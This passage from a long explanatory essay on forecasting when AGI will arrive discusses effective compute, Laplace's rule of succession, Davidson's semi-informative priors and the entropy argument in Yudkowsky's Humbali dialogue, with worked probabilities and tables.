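The reply depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate after spending levels off. This is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and companies have been hiring more researchers every year. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as the growth of the largest run, the yearly chance after 2030 would be 2.4% and the median would be autumn 2037. So whether AGI is likely to come "much later" depends at least as much on algorithms as on money and chips, and algorithmic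 progress is harder to measure or predict.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems that can do some research tasks help improve chips and algorithms. Tom Davidson modeled this effect in a report for Open Philanthropy. In a simple calculation without such automation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude of effective compute took eight years. A more careful model that included research bottlenecks gave twelve years, and adding automation reduced this to about five.

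Davidson used the same distribution over training requirements as Cotra, but his median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gave for her forecast. The difference came from this feedback, higher limits on spending, and the assumption that developers could make up for weaker models by running them with huge amounts of compute.

### Can a prior cover a moving requirement?

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to this method. He says nobody knows how much compute AGI requires at a given time, or how fast that amount falls as knowledge grows. He thinks ignorance of either invalidates a predicted date, no matter how well forecasters can chart the available computing power.

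He illustrates this with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out when the world was in danger without knowing today's minimum. In the same way, a forecaster who knows that the compute requirement is falling can't tell when the largest run will meet it without knowing how high the requirement is now.

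Effective compute is the usual reply. Let R₀ be the requirement with the methods of a reference year, and let A(t) be the gain in efficiency since then. The requirement at time t is R₀/A(t), so a run is large enough when

C(t) ≥ R₀/A(t), or equivalently A(t) · C(t) ≥ R₀.

The left side of the last inequality is effective compute. The requirement, R₀, is now fixed rather than falling, so the forecaster can spread a prior over it as before. Open Philanthropy uses this approach with 2020 as the reference year, so one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might count as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

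This is a good answer to the complaint that the requirement moves. It also shows that not knowing the speed of algorithmic progress is less damaging than Yudkowsky suggests. Under a log-uniform prior, the probability of AGI by a given date is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute until the largest run reaches the top of the range. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate can therefore average over the possible rates. Suppose the yearly efficiency gain is constant but could be anything from onefold, meaning no progress, to tenfold. An even spread over that factor gives a median of 5.1 years in the standard example, while an even spread over its logarithm gives 5.8. The choice of variable again affects the date, but only by about nine months.

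The reply is weaker on how the requirement depends on knowledge. Researchers measure efficiency gains on tasks that models can already do, by comparing how much compute old and new methods need for the same result. AGI might depend on different improvements. A technique that cuts the compute needed to train language models to a third might do nothing for an ability they lack. A new idea might also cut the requirement for AGI a thousandfold without having shown up in any earlier trend, and a smooth curve for A(t) would not show when to expect it. In the standard example, a discovery that suddenly lowered the requirement by four orders of magnitude would add 29 percentage points to the probability of AGI, as long as the largest run was still at least four orders of magnitude below the top of the range.

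Forecasts based on effective compute also assume that R₀ exists. Davidson states that his framework assumes some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. The framework leaves out the possibility that AGI needs a new paradigm. If Yudkowsky was right that scaling up GPT-3's design would have stopped bringing improvements, the compute requirement for that design would be infinite, and dividing it by three every year would never make it finite. A forecaster can set aside some probability for this case, but to date the missing discovery they need a separate prior over the years until someone makes it.

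## What would ignorance about the number of years look like?

We can set a prior over the years until AGI without considering compute, starting from how long people have tried and failed to build it. The oldest rule for doing this comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. At a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Toby Ord described the same rule as a way to set a prior for events that have never happened.

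### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that each year of research is a trial that produces AGI with the same unknown probability p. Laplace expressed his ignorance of p with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the prior gives

P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more trials fail after n have already failed. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

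1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Open Philanthropy in March 2021, begins by applying this rule to AGI. It counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and 2036 was 16 years away, so the rule gives a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 20%.

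The rule is too optimistic at the start of the count. With n = 0 and m = 1, the formula gives 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected an even chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead, the chance is even within a month and 99% within ten years. The length of a trial matters much less after decades of failure, and counting in months from 1956 still gives 20% by 2036. But Davidson argues that the rule's early optimism carries over into later forecasts. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year should start with a lower probability, which also lowers the probability for 2036.

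The uniform prior over p also depends on a choice of variable. One could instead describe the same chance by its odds, p/(1 − p), or by the logarithm of its odds, as discussed under the LessWrong post *Rethinking Laplace’s rule of succession*. A uniform prior over the log-odds is improper, and if every trial so far has failed, it leaves no chance of success. Jeffreys's general rule didn't help with a bare compute threshold, but it applies here because the probability of n failures, (1 − p)^n, varies smoothly with p. The rule gives p a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 11%.

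We still have to choose a prior if we avoid the continuous variable. Zabell (1989) begins his account of Laplace's rule with a finite version, because he thinks the infinite element in the usual version is unnecessary and can mislead. If a box holds 100 tickets, one for each year of a century, and every number of winning tickets from 0 to 100 is equally likely, then after n losing draws the next ticket wins with probability 1/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. But we could instead treat every sequence of winning and losing tickets as equally likely. The next ticket would then have a 50% chance of winning however many had lost, so we could learn nothing from the failures.

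### A rule that doesn't need trials

Shrinking the trials removes the arbitrary choice between months and years. Suppose T years have passed without AGI and each trial lasts d years. Then n = T/d, and the next t years contain t/d trials, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of t/(T + t + d). As d shrinks toward zero, this becomes t/(T + t). The chance of waiting at least t more years is then

P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

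Setting t = T gives 1/2, so the median further wait equals the time that has already passed.

A symmetry argument gives almost the same result. Someone with no idea of the time scale might think that AGI is as likely to arrive in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. After T years of failure, the chance of waiting at least t more years then depends only on the ratio of t to T, and it must have the form (T/(T + t))^a for some positive number a, which the symmetry doesn't determine. If a = 1/2, the median further wait is three times as long as the time already passed.

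The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument that implies a = 1. Suppose that we are at a random moment in the period between the start of AI research and AGI. The fraction of the period that has passed, T/(T + remaining years), is then equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. At least t years remain exactly when this fraction is at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) reaches the same formula by correcting Laplace's rule for events in continuous time. If S events happened in the last T years, the corrected rule gives a probability of 1 − (T/(T + t))^S for at least one more in the next t years. With no events so far, S is 0 and so is the probability. Sevilla and Erdil therefore advise adding one imaginary event, which makes S = 1 and gives Gott's result. Their rule is closely related to Jaynes's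 prior of 1/λ for an unknown rate λ. If no events have happened, that prior leaves all the probability on rates of practically zero. Adding the imaginary event multiplies the prior by λ, which makes it flat. So although this rule doesn't need trials, it still depends on an even spread over one particular variable, the rate.

Gott's assumption of a random moment is also open to dispute. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's post about Davidson's work, argues that we should think of ourselves as a random person interested in AI timing rather than as living at a random time. There are far more such people now than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within one doubling of the end. The number of AI papers has grown by about 11% a year, doubling every six or seven years, so this argument would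 give an even chance of AGI within the next six or seven years. But as long as growth was equally fast, it would have given the same answer in 1970 and in every year since, despite decades of failure to build AGI.

### When did the attempt begin?

The formula T/(T + t) requires a start date, and the choice can change the forecast severalfold. The table shows the formula's results at the end of 2026 if AGI has not arrived by then. All the start dates except 2012 come from Davidson's list of candidates.

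| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers were trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols | 2.6% | 2402 |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 2107 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, at a billion dollars | 28% | 2052 |
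| 2012 | Deep neural networks took the lead in image recognition | 42% | 2040 |

Someone who starts counting from 2012 is claiming that the earlier failures show little about whether today's methods will work. That may be right, but it is a judgment about AI. People probably find 2012 a natural start because progress has been fast since then, and a forecaster who claims to know only how many years have passed can't use that fact.

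The rule also implies that AGI becomes less likely in any given year as time passes without it. The hazard rate, the probability that AGI arrives in the next year given that it hasn't yet, is about 1/T. Counting from 1956, that is 1.4% now and would be 1.2% in 2036. Under the log-uniform prior in the standard example, the hazard rate rises instead. That prior gives equal probability to each of the next twenty years, so the rate is 5% in the first year, 10% after ten years without AGI, and 100% in the last. It rises because the prior has an upper limit, so each year without AGI leaves a smaller range in which the requirement could lie. The rule has no upper limit, so each year without AGI is a reason to think that AGI is harder than expected.

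### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson kept Laplace's trials but replaced the uniform prior over p with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The numbers a and b work like successes and failures seen before the first trial, so he calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. The chance that the first trial succeeds is a/(a + b), and after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is a/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1.

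The number of virtual successes controls how much people learn from failure. Suppose the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/100 and 50 years then go by without it. With a = 0.1 the chance for the next year falls to 1/600, which Davidson found far too large a drop after such an unsurprising run of failures. With a = 10 it falls only to 1/105 after 50 years and 1/110 after 100, which he found too small. He preferred values from 0.5 to 1 and mostly used 1, which gives 1/150 after 50 years. With a = 1, the chance of success within m more trials is

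m/(b + n + m).

His central first-trial probability was 1/300, which means b = 299. For the years from 2020 to 2036, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The 299 virtual failures have the same effect as three more centuries of real ones, and they make the start date much less important. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the result only to 4.8%, and moving it back to 1650 lowers the result to 2.3%.

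The forecast therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that someone in 1956 should have had a median forecast of about 300 years until AGI. Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble the development of AGI in some way.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
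|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
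| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successful examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Successes are easier to remember than failures, so his conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success in a century, which gives 1/300. The conjectures have the best data, and about one in 170 unsolved ones is solved each year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

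A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum commented under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that the same prior should then work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson's limit of 1/100 is meant to address this. He supposed that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and thought it implausible that more than about one would arrive every twenty years on average. If each of the ten had the 4.2% chance he gives AGI of arriving by 2036, the expected number by then would be about 0.4, which is believable. This shows only that the estimate isn't absurdly high, not whether AGI is a typical member of the group.

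### Years, researchers or compute?

When the number of researchers keeps growing, a calendar year doesn't represent a fixed amount of effort. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spanned several orders of magnitude. If each additional researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in the number of researchers would concentrate most of the probability in a couple of decades.

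To set the first-trial probability, he assumed the calendar-year version would be right for a field growing at a typical rate. He took that rate to be 4.3% a year, the growth rate of American research since 1930. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained about 2.5 times as many trials as in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The probability is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. His range was 2% to 15%.

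In the version based on compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson had two ways to set the first-trial probability for this version. One was to compare compute with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson counted five doublings of compute as one doubling of research.

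The other way was to use biological anchors. His lifetime anchor gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10^24 FLOP, starting from the compute a dollar bought in 1956. His evolution anchor puts the 50% point at 10^41 FLOP. It starts from 10^21 FLOP, the compute a brain uses in two weeks, because he assumed developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its bugs. He also tried a log-uniform prior from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability reserved for higher requirements.

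| How the prior over compute is set | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |

He weighted all eight figures about equally and arrived at 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%. His lower-compute scenario has turned out to be very cautious, since it assumes only 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, and the largest training runs had already grown by about that much by 2026.

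The evolution anchor gives a higher probability than the lifetime anchor, although it assumes that AGI takes far more compute, because it has far fewer failed trials to account for. Each trial here is an order of magnitude of compute. The evolution anchor's median is 20 orders of magnitude above its starting point, and by 2020 the largest run had covered only 2.5 of them. In the cheaper scenario the chance is therefore 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. The lifetime anchor's median is a similar distance from its starting point, about 18 orders of magnitude, but by 2020 the largest run had covered nearly all of that distance without producing AGI.

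In the standard example, the evolution anchor gives a probability of 7/(20 + 6 + 7), or 21%, for AGI by the end of 2036, while the log-uniform prior gives 50%. Both use 10^41 FLOP, but the log-uniform prior treats it as an upper limit and the evolution anchor as a median. Davidson thought the log-uniform prior was better for anyone confident of such a limit, because a beta prior then behaves badly. A beta prior required to put 90% of the probability between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP puts more than half of it below 10^23.

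### How the versions combine into 8%

Davidson didn't think any single version was right, so he gave each a weight. The weights form a hyperprior, or a prior over priors. They must change as evidence comes in, because a version that assigned a high probability to early success has predicted less accurately than one that didn't.

He used a simple example to show why fixed weights fail. A button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and both possibilities are equally likely. The first press therefore has a 25% chance of making a sound. Someone who never changed the weights would also give every later press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't exceed 50%, however many times they press it.

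Suppose someone forecasting AGI starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the weights have shifted to 7%, 36% and 56%. These give a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

In his central case, Davidson gives calendar years, researcher-years and compute an initial weight of 30% each, and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. After updating on the failure to build AGI by 2020, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 was 1%, using a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on compute and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate was 18%, using a first-trial probability of 1/100, a start date of 2000 for most of the weight, and more emphasis on compute and researchers.

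This result depends more on biology than one might expect from a method based on ignorance. Of the 30 percentage points of weight on compute, 15 go to the evolution anchor and 10 to the lifetime anchor. Davidson acknowledged that using them departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, but he included them because they gave results broadly similar to his other methods. If someone who shares Yudkowsky's objection moved those 25 points to the comparison with research, the central estimate would fall, but only to roughly 6%.

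Past failures to build AGI lower its probability less than people often assume, and they are a better argument against expecting AGI very soon than against expecting it at all. Davidson considered counting from 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always tried to automate their work. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that he counted the years before 1956 as only about 140 to 220 modern ones. With those years included, Laplace's first-trial probability of one half still gives a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036. To get down to 1%, a forecaster must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

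### Is a constant chance per trial the wrong model?

AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, and most people would say later years had a better chance because researchers could build on earlier work. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes this objection to using Laplace's rule for AI, since the rule treats every trial alike while technology improves. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's work, called the approach useless and denied that there is a clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later ones.

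Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but thought it made little difference by 2020. He tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own beta prior. The chance of AGI each year then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. He set each model to give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the first century. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. After fifty years, a model in which researchers had to complete ten steps in order also gave chances within a factor of about two of the original's.

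These models stay close to the original because they include no information about how many steps are left, and there may be only one. If a forecaster knows that several remain, the probability is much lower. Under Laplace's rule, a single unsolved problem that researchers have worked on since 1956 has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If three independent problems remain, the chance of solving all of them by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson deliberately excluded such information, along with anything else about how AI systems work or how close they are to AGI.

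His reply is convincing for someone who has no view of the remaining steps. It also partly answers the complaint about the first trial, because nobody has to believe in a first trial. Davidson suggests treating the prior as a distribution over the total years, research or compute that AGI requires. The first-trial probability then only sets the median. He estimated that another reasonable distribution with similar inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admitted his argument for this wasn't conclusive. The inputs are harder to defend than the shape of the distribution. Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/1000 changes the calendar-year result sixfold, and the evidence for either is a short list of loosely similar projects.

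The prior also needs adjusting for what people can observe about current AI. In 2021, Davidson noted that the state of AI might already rule out AGI for the next few years. If one assumes that AGI doesn't arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Evidence of rapid progress could raise the estimate again, but his method doesn't include such evidence.

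The work made Davidson more suspicious of priors justified by their simplicity or symmetry. He recommends basing a prior on several reference classes wherever possible, and warns against assuming that something will last about as long again as it already has. For example, a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) concludes from Davidson's results that AGI this century is at least plausible and that the failures so far are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. It puts the 10% point of his central forecast at about 2044. His later model, which includes feedback from automation, has a median of 2043.

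## Does admitting that one may be wrong push the date later?

People often tell forecasters who expect AGI soon that they might be wrong, and usually mean that they should move their forecast later. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, an invented character named Humbali, who champions humility throughout, makes a mathematical version of this argument. At the end, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks Yudkowsky whether he thinks the organisation argues like Humbali, and he says no. He included the argument because he had recently met someone who seemed puzzled, even offended, that he wasn't moving his own forecast toward Open Philanthropy's.

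### Humbali's argument

Open Philanthropy's median date in the dialogue is 2050. Yudkowsky declines to name a year, but concedes that his behaviour suggests a median well before that. Humbali replies that a forecaster with an earlier median puts more probability, on average, into each year in which AGI might arrive, so the forecast has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that anyone who doubts such a forecast should move toward maximum entropy, and takes this to mean expecting AGI later.

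Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With n equally likely possibilities this equals ln n, so it is 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.79 for a die. The unit is called the nat when the logarithm is the natural one, as it is here. For a continuous quantity with density p(x), the formula becomes

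H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

and an even spread over L years has an entropy of ln L nats.

Humbali's arithmetic works for some pairs of forecasts. With steady growth in compute, the log-uniform prior in the standard example gives each of the next twenty years a 5% chance, so its entropy is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and its median is ten years away. An even spread over sixty years has an entropy of 4.1 nats and a median thirty years away. Moving from the first forecast to the second raises the entropy and makes the median twenty years later.

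### The 50,000-year forecast

Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. He imagines a forecaster who knows only that our species has existed for 50,000 years without building AGI, and who therefore expects it to take about another 50,000 years. Humbali agrees that this forecast is less confident than his own. He even thinks it a little too unconfident, since people know something about how AGI might come about.

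The T/(T + t) rule gives exactly this median when T is 50,000 years. Its density is T/(T + t)², which has an entropy of ln T + 2, or 12.8 nats. A uniform distribution would have to cover about 370,000 years to have the same entropy. By Humbali's standard, a forecaster who doubts a twenty-year or sixty-year forecast should move toward the T/(T + t) forecast.

But the same rule gives a probability of 50,000/51,000, or 98%, that AGI will not arrive for at least another thousand years, and a 0.06% chance that it will arrive in the next thirty. When Yudkowsky describes someone who puts 99% on no AGI for a millennium, Humbali admits that he would call that person overconfident.

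Both of his reactions make sense because they concern different questions. The forecast leaves the year of AGI's arrival very uncertain, but leaves little doubt about whether it will arrive this millennium. The entropy for that yes-or-no question is only about 0.1 nats, far below the 0.69 of an even chance. A distribution can't be maximally uncertain about every question at once, so advice to be less confident is incomplete unless it specifies the question.

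Humbali then retreats to claiming that a wide forecast with a median thirty years away is about as uncertain as anybody could be. A wider forecast would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, a narrower one would mean that it probably will, and both conclusions sound overconfident to him.

This only shows that a forecast with a median of thirty years puts a 50% probability on AGI arriving within thirty years. Every forecast puts 50% on arrival by its own median, whether that is ten years or three centuries. Humbali picked the date first and then used it to judge everyone's confidence.

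### Entropy relative to what?

The formula for a continuous quantity contains a choice that is easy to miss. Written in full, it is

H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx,

where m is the density of the base measure, the weighting of possibilities relative to which one computes the entropy. Setting m(x) = 1 gives the formula above and counts every year alike. Setting m(x) = 1/x counts every order of magnitude alike.

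A short proof shows how much depends on m. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z = 1. Suppose we rescale m so that its total over the range is 1, like that of p. Putting z = m/p gives

H = ∫ p ln(m/p) dx ≤ ∫ (m − p) dx = 1 − 1 = 0.

The entropy reaches its maximum, zero, only if p equals m everywhere. Without the rescaling, the maximum would be a different number, but the same distribution would reach it. So if nothing else constrains the forecast, maximizing entropy returns the base measure m. Advice to move toward maximum entropy amounts to advice to move toward m, which someone has to choose beforehand.

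Choosing the prior with maximum entropy is another form of the principle of indifference, and it also leaves open which variable to use. Each of the six priors for the standard example has the highest possible entropy over its own range, computed in its own variable. A maximum-entropy prior can therefore give a chance of 1 in 10 million, or of 74%, that the requirement is met by the end of 2036.

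Humbali gives every year equal weight. Equal weights are easy to justify for cards in a shuffled deck, where swapping any two leaves everything one knows about the deck unchanged, but a forecaster's knowledge of AI distinguishes 2030 from 2900. Equal weights also fail to produce a forecast if the future has no fixed end. Doubling the length of an even spread adds 0.69 nats of entropy and doubles the median time until advanced AI. This can be repeated forever, so there is no maximum-entropy distribution to move toward.

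His retreat to thirty years avoids that problem by changing the base measure. He first treated calendar time as the neutral standard, but when that implied a wait of tens of thousands of years, he replaced it with his own forecast. Any forecast has the highest possible entropy relative to itself, so anyone could defend any forecast this way.

### Two priors over the same century

Suppose AGI is certain to arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. One forecaster spreads belief evenly over the number of years, and another evenly over the logarithm of that number.

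When time is measured in years, the uniform prior has density 1/99 and entropy ln 99, or 4.60 nats. The log-uniform prior has density 1/(x ln 100), so its entropy is the average of ln x plus ln(ln 100). The average of ln x is half of ln 100, so the entropy is 2.30 + 1.53 = 3.83 nats.

Let v = ln x, which runs from 0 to 4.61. The log-uniform prior is flat over v and has an entropy of ln 4.61, or 1.53 nats. The uniform prior has a density of x/99 over v, by the change-of-variable formula. Its entropy is ln 99 minus the average of ln x. That average is 3.65 under this prior, so the entropy is 0.94 nats.

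| Prior over 1 to 100 years | Entropy in years (nats) | Entropy in log-years (nats) | Median | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.60 | 0.94 | About 50 years | 9% |
| Log-uniform | 3.83 | 1.53 | 10 years | 50% |

Measured by entropy, the uniform prior is more uncertain than the log-uniform prior in years but less uncertain in log-years. Changing the unit from years to months doesn't affect this, because it adds 2.48 nats to both entropies on the linear scale and leaves the gap between them the same. A forecaster with a median of 25 years who wants to be "more uncertain" would move the median later if they measured entropy in years and sooner if they measured it in log-years.

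Humbali's conclusion can fail even if everyone agrees to count in years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a forecast like Open Philanthropy's can be given higher entropy by moving probability from its peak around 2050 to earlier years, especially those close to the present. Suppose a forecast gives 10% to the next twenty years, 60% to the twenty after that and 30% to the following sixty, spread evenly within each period. Its entropy is 4.22 nats and its median is 33 years. Moving 25 percentage points from the second period to the first raises the entropy to 4.42 nats and lowers the median to 29 years.

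### Which way does doubt move a forecast?

Several readers of the dialogue gave Humbali a simpler answer, that a probability distribution already expresses uncertainty. If a forecaster has allowed for the ways their model might fail, the question "what if you're wrong?" gives them no new information, and the median should stay where it is. This is right in principle, but people often publish a model's output without making that allowance, and they then have a reason to widen the forecast.

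Suppose a forecaster's model spreads AGI evenly over the next twenty years, with a median of ten, and the forecaster gives the model 80% weight. The other 20% goes to a fallback, the distribution they would use if the model were worthless. If the fallback is the uniform prior over 1 to 100 years, the median moves to about 12 years. If it is the log-uniform prior, the median stays at 10. Even the 50,000-year forecast would move the median only to 12.5 years, because the model's share alone puts half of the total probability before then.

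If someone's model gives a range of 20 to 60 years with a median of 40, putting the same 20% on the log-uniform fallback makes the median earlier, at 37. The median of such a mixture always lies between the medians of its two parts, so doubt moves the date toward the fallback's median, which may be earlier. One of the readers made a similar point, that a forecaster who discovers a mistake in their model should go back toward what they believed before relying on it, which needn't be the distribution with the most entropy. For example, someone who thought they had seen a phone fall upward would be very unsure what the next one will do, but would become confident again on learning that they had been mistaken about what they saw.

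Doubt about one part of a model can make both earlier and later dates more likely. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Suppose AGI required twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Twofold growth, which lengthens the 22 years by about the same factor that 10.7-fold growth shortens them, would take 40 years. A forecaster who gave each rate a one-third probability would keep the median of 22 years, but would also see a one-in-three chance of AGI in 12.

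Cotra's model used single values for quantities like this. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticized the model for this and argued that it was probably overconfident. According to the retrospective, treating those quantities as uncertain could have given more weight to very early dates. The original forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the median date that people were discussing by early 2026. Humbali would have presented this forecast as the humble one, but admitting more doubt about it would have meant taking short timelines more seriously.

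Astral Codex Ten describes a habit similar to Humbali's, which it calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". People notice that a forecast might be wrong and conclude that they can keep expecting nothing unusual. This treats life continuing as normal as the default, which itself needs to be justified. Some specific doubts are reasons to expect later dates, such as doubt that any amount of compute would be enough with current methods, while others, such as the possibility of an unexpected algorithmic discovery, are reasons to expect earlier ones. Yudkowsky remarks that it is much easier to worry that a forecast is wrong than to tell whether it is too early or too late.

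### Should doubt move one toward other forecasters?

Humbali finally drops his mathematical argument and says that anyone who isn't infinitely arrogant should move at least a little toward what other people think. Yudkowsky asks which people, and whether this would mean polling everyone on Earth. Humbali says no, he means himself, or the people he spends time with and considers credible. He says he did move his own estimate toward theirs, but his median hardly changed because the opinions he could remember fell about evenly on either side of it.

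Although the exchange is a caricature, part of Humbali's position is right. Other forecasters may know things that one doesn't, in which case their dates are evidence about AI. How much weight those dates deserve depends on what the forecasters have studied, how well their earlier forecasts did, and whether they reached their views independently. None of this has to do with entropy. A narrow forecast from someone with an excellent record deserves more weight than a wide one from someone who is guessing, and following it might narrow one's own forecast.

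People can adopt opinions from one another, so their forecasts may not be independent evidence. Another comment under the essay accuses Humbali of asking to count the same evidence twice. If ten people took their dates from Cotra's report, their forecasts add little evidence beyond the report itself.

The record of AI forecasters is another reason for care. Yudkowsky cites the writer Charles Platt's generalization that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years after the date of the forecast. A reader who looked at a collection of past predictions thought the usable data began only around 1994, but found a median interval of roughly 35 years since then. If forecasters keep giving the same interval as the years pass, it may reflect what sounds reasonable more than what they know about AI.

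Deferring to a respected estimate doesn't reliably lead to later dates either. In the scene set in 1988, Humbali insists that uncertain people should centre their forecasts on Moravec's date of 2010. Someone who expected AGI around 2050 would have had to move decades earlier to satisfy him. By 2006 he wants them to centre on the 10^43 operations of evolution instead.

A theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 also seems to support deference. It shows that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior can't disagree about a probability while each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But people who disagree about AGI often start from different priors, and the theorem doesn't determine whose prior to adopt. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues less formally for wide forecasts, citing the lasting disagreement among informed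 people, which is evidence about how reliable they are.

Yudkowsky writes that Open Philanthropy's report didn't change his estimate at all, and that he doesn't yet regard his critics as his equals on the subject. His refutation of Humbali's entropy argument supports neither claim. Someone who accepts his objection to biological anchors can still think that people who spent months studying the cost of training know something useful about it.

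He does make one correction for his own fallibility. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human intelligence, and he once painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He now moves his dates a little later because events have tended to come later than he expected. That is a good reason to expect AGI later, because his errors have mostly run in one direction. Cotra's forecast was too late, so a forecaster who had made her mistake should correct toward earlier dates.

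## How should the prior change as evidence comes in?

The evidence about the compute requirement consists mainly of training runs that did not produce AGI. A log-uniform prior is easy to update on these failures. Suppose the requirement lies between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the range in Christiano's original estimate. The first four of these twenty orders of magnitude get 20% of the probability. If developers cross those four without success, sixteen remain, and the next four get 4/16, or 25%. If developers cross those too, the following four get 33%.

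The first four failures also raise the median from 10^33 to 10^35 FLOP. So if compute grows at a steady rate, each year without AGI moves the median date half a year later.

### When is it right to cut off the bottom of the range?

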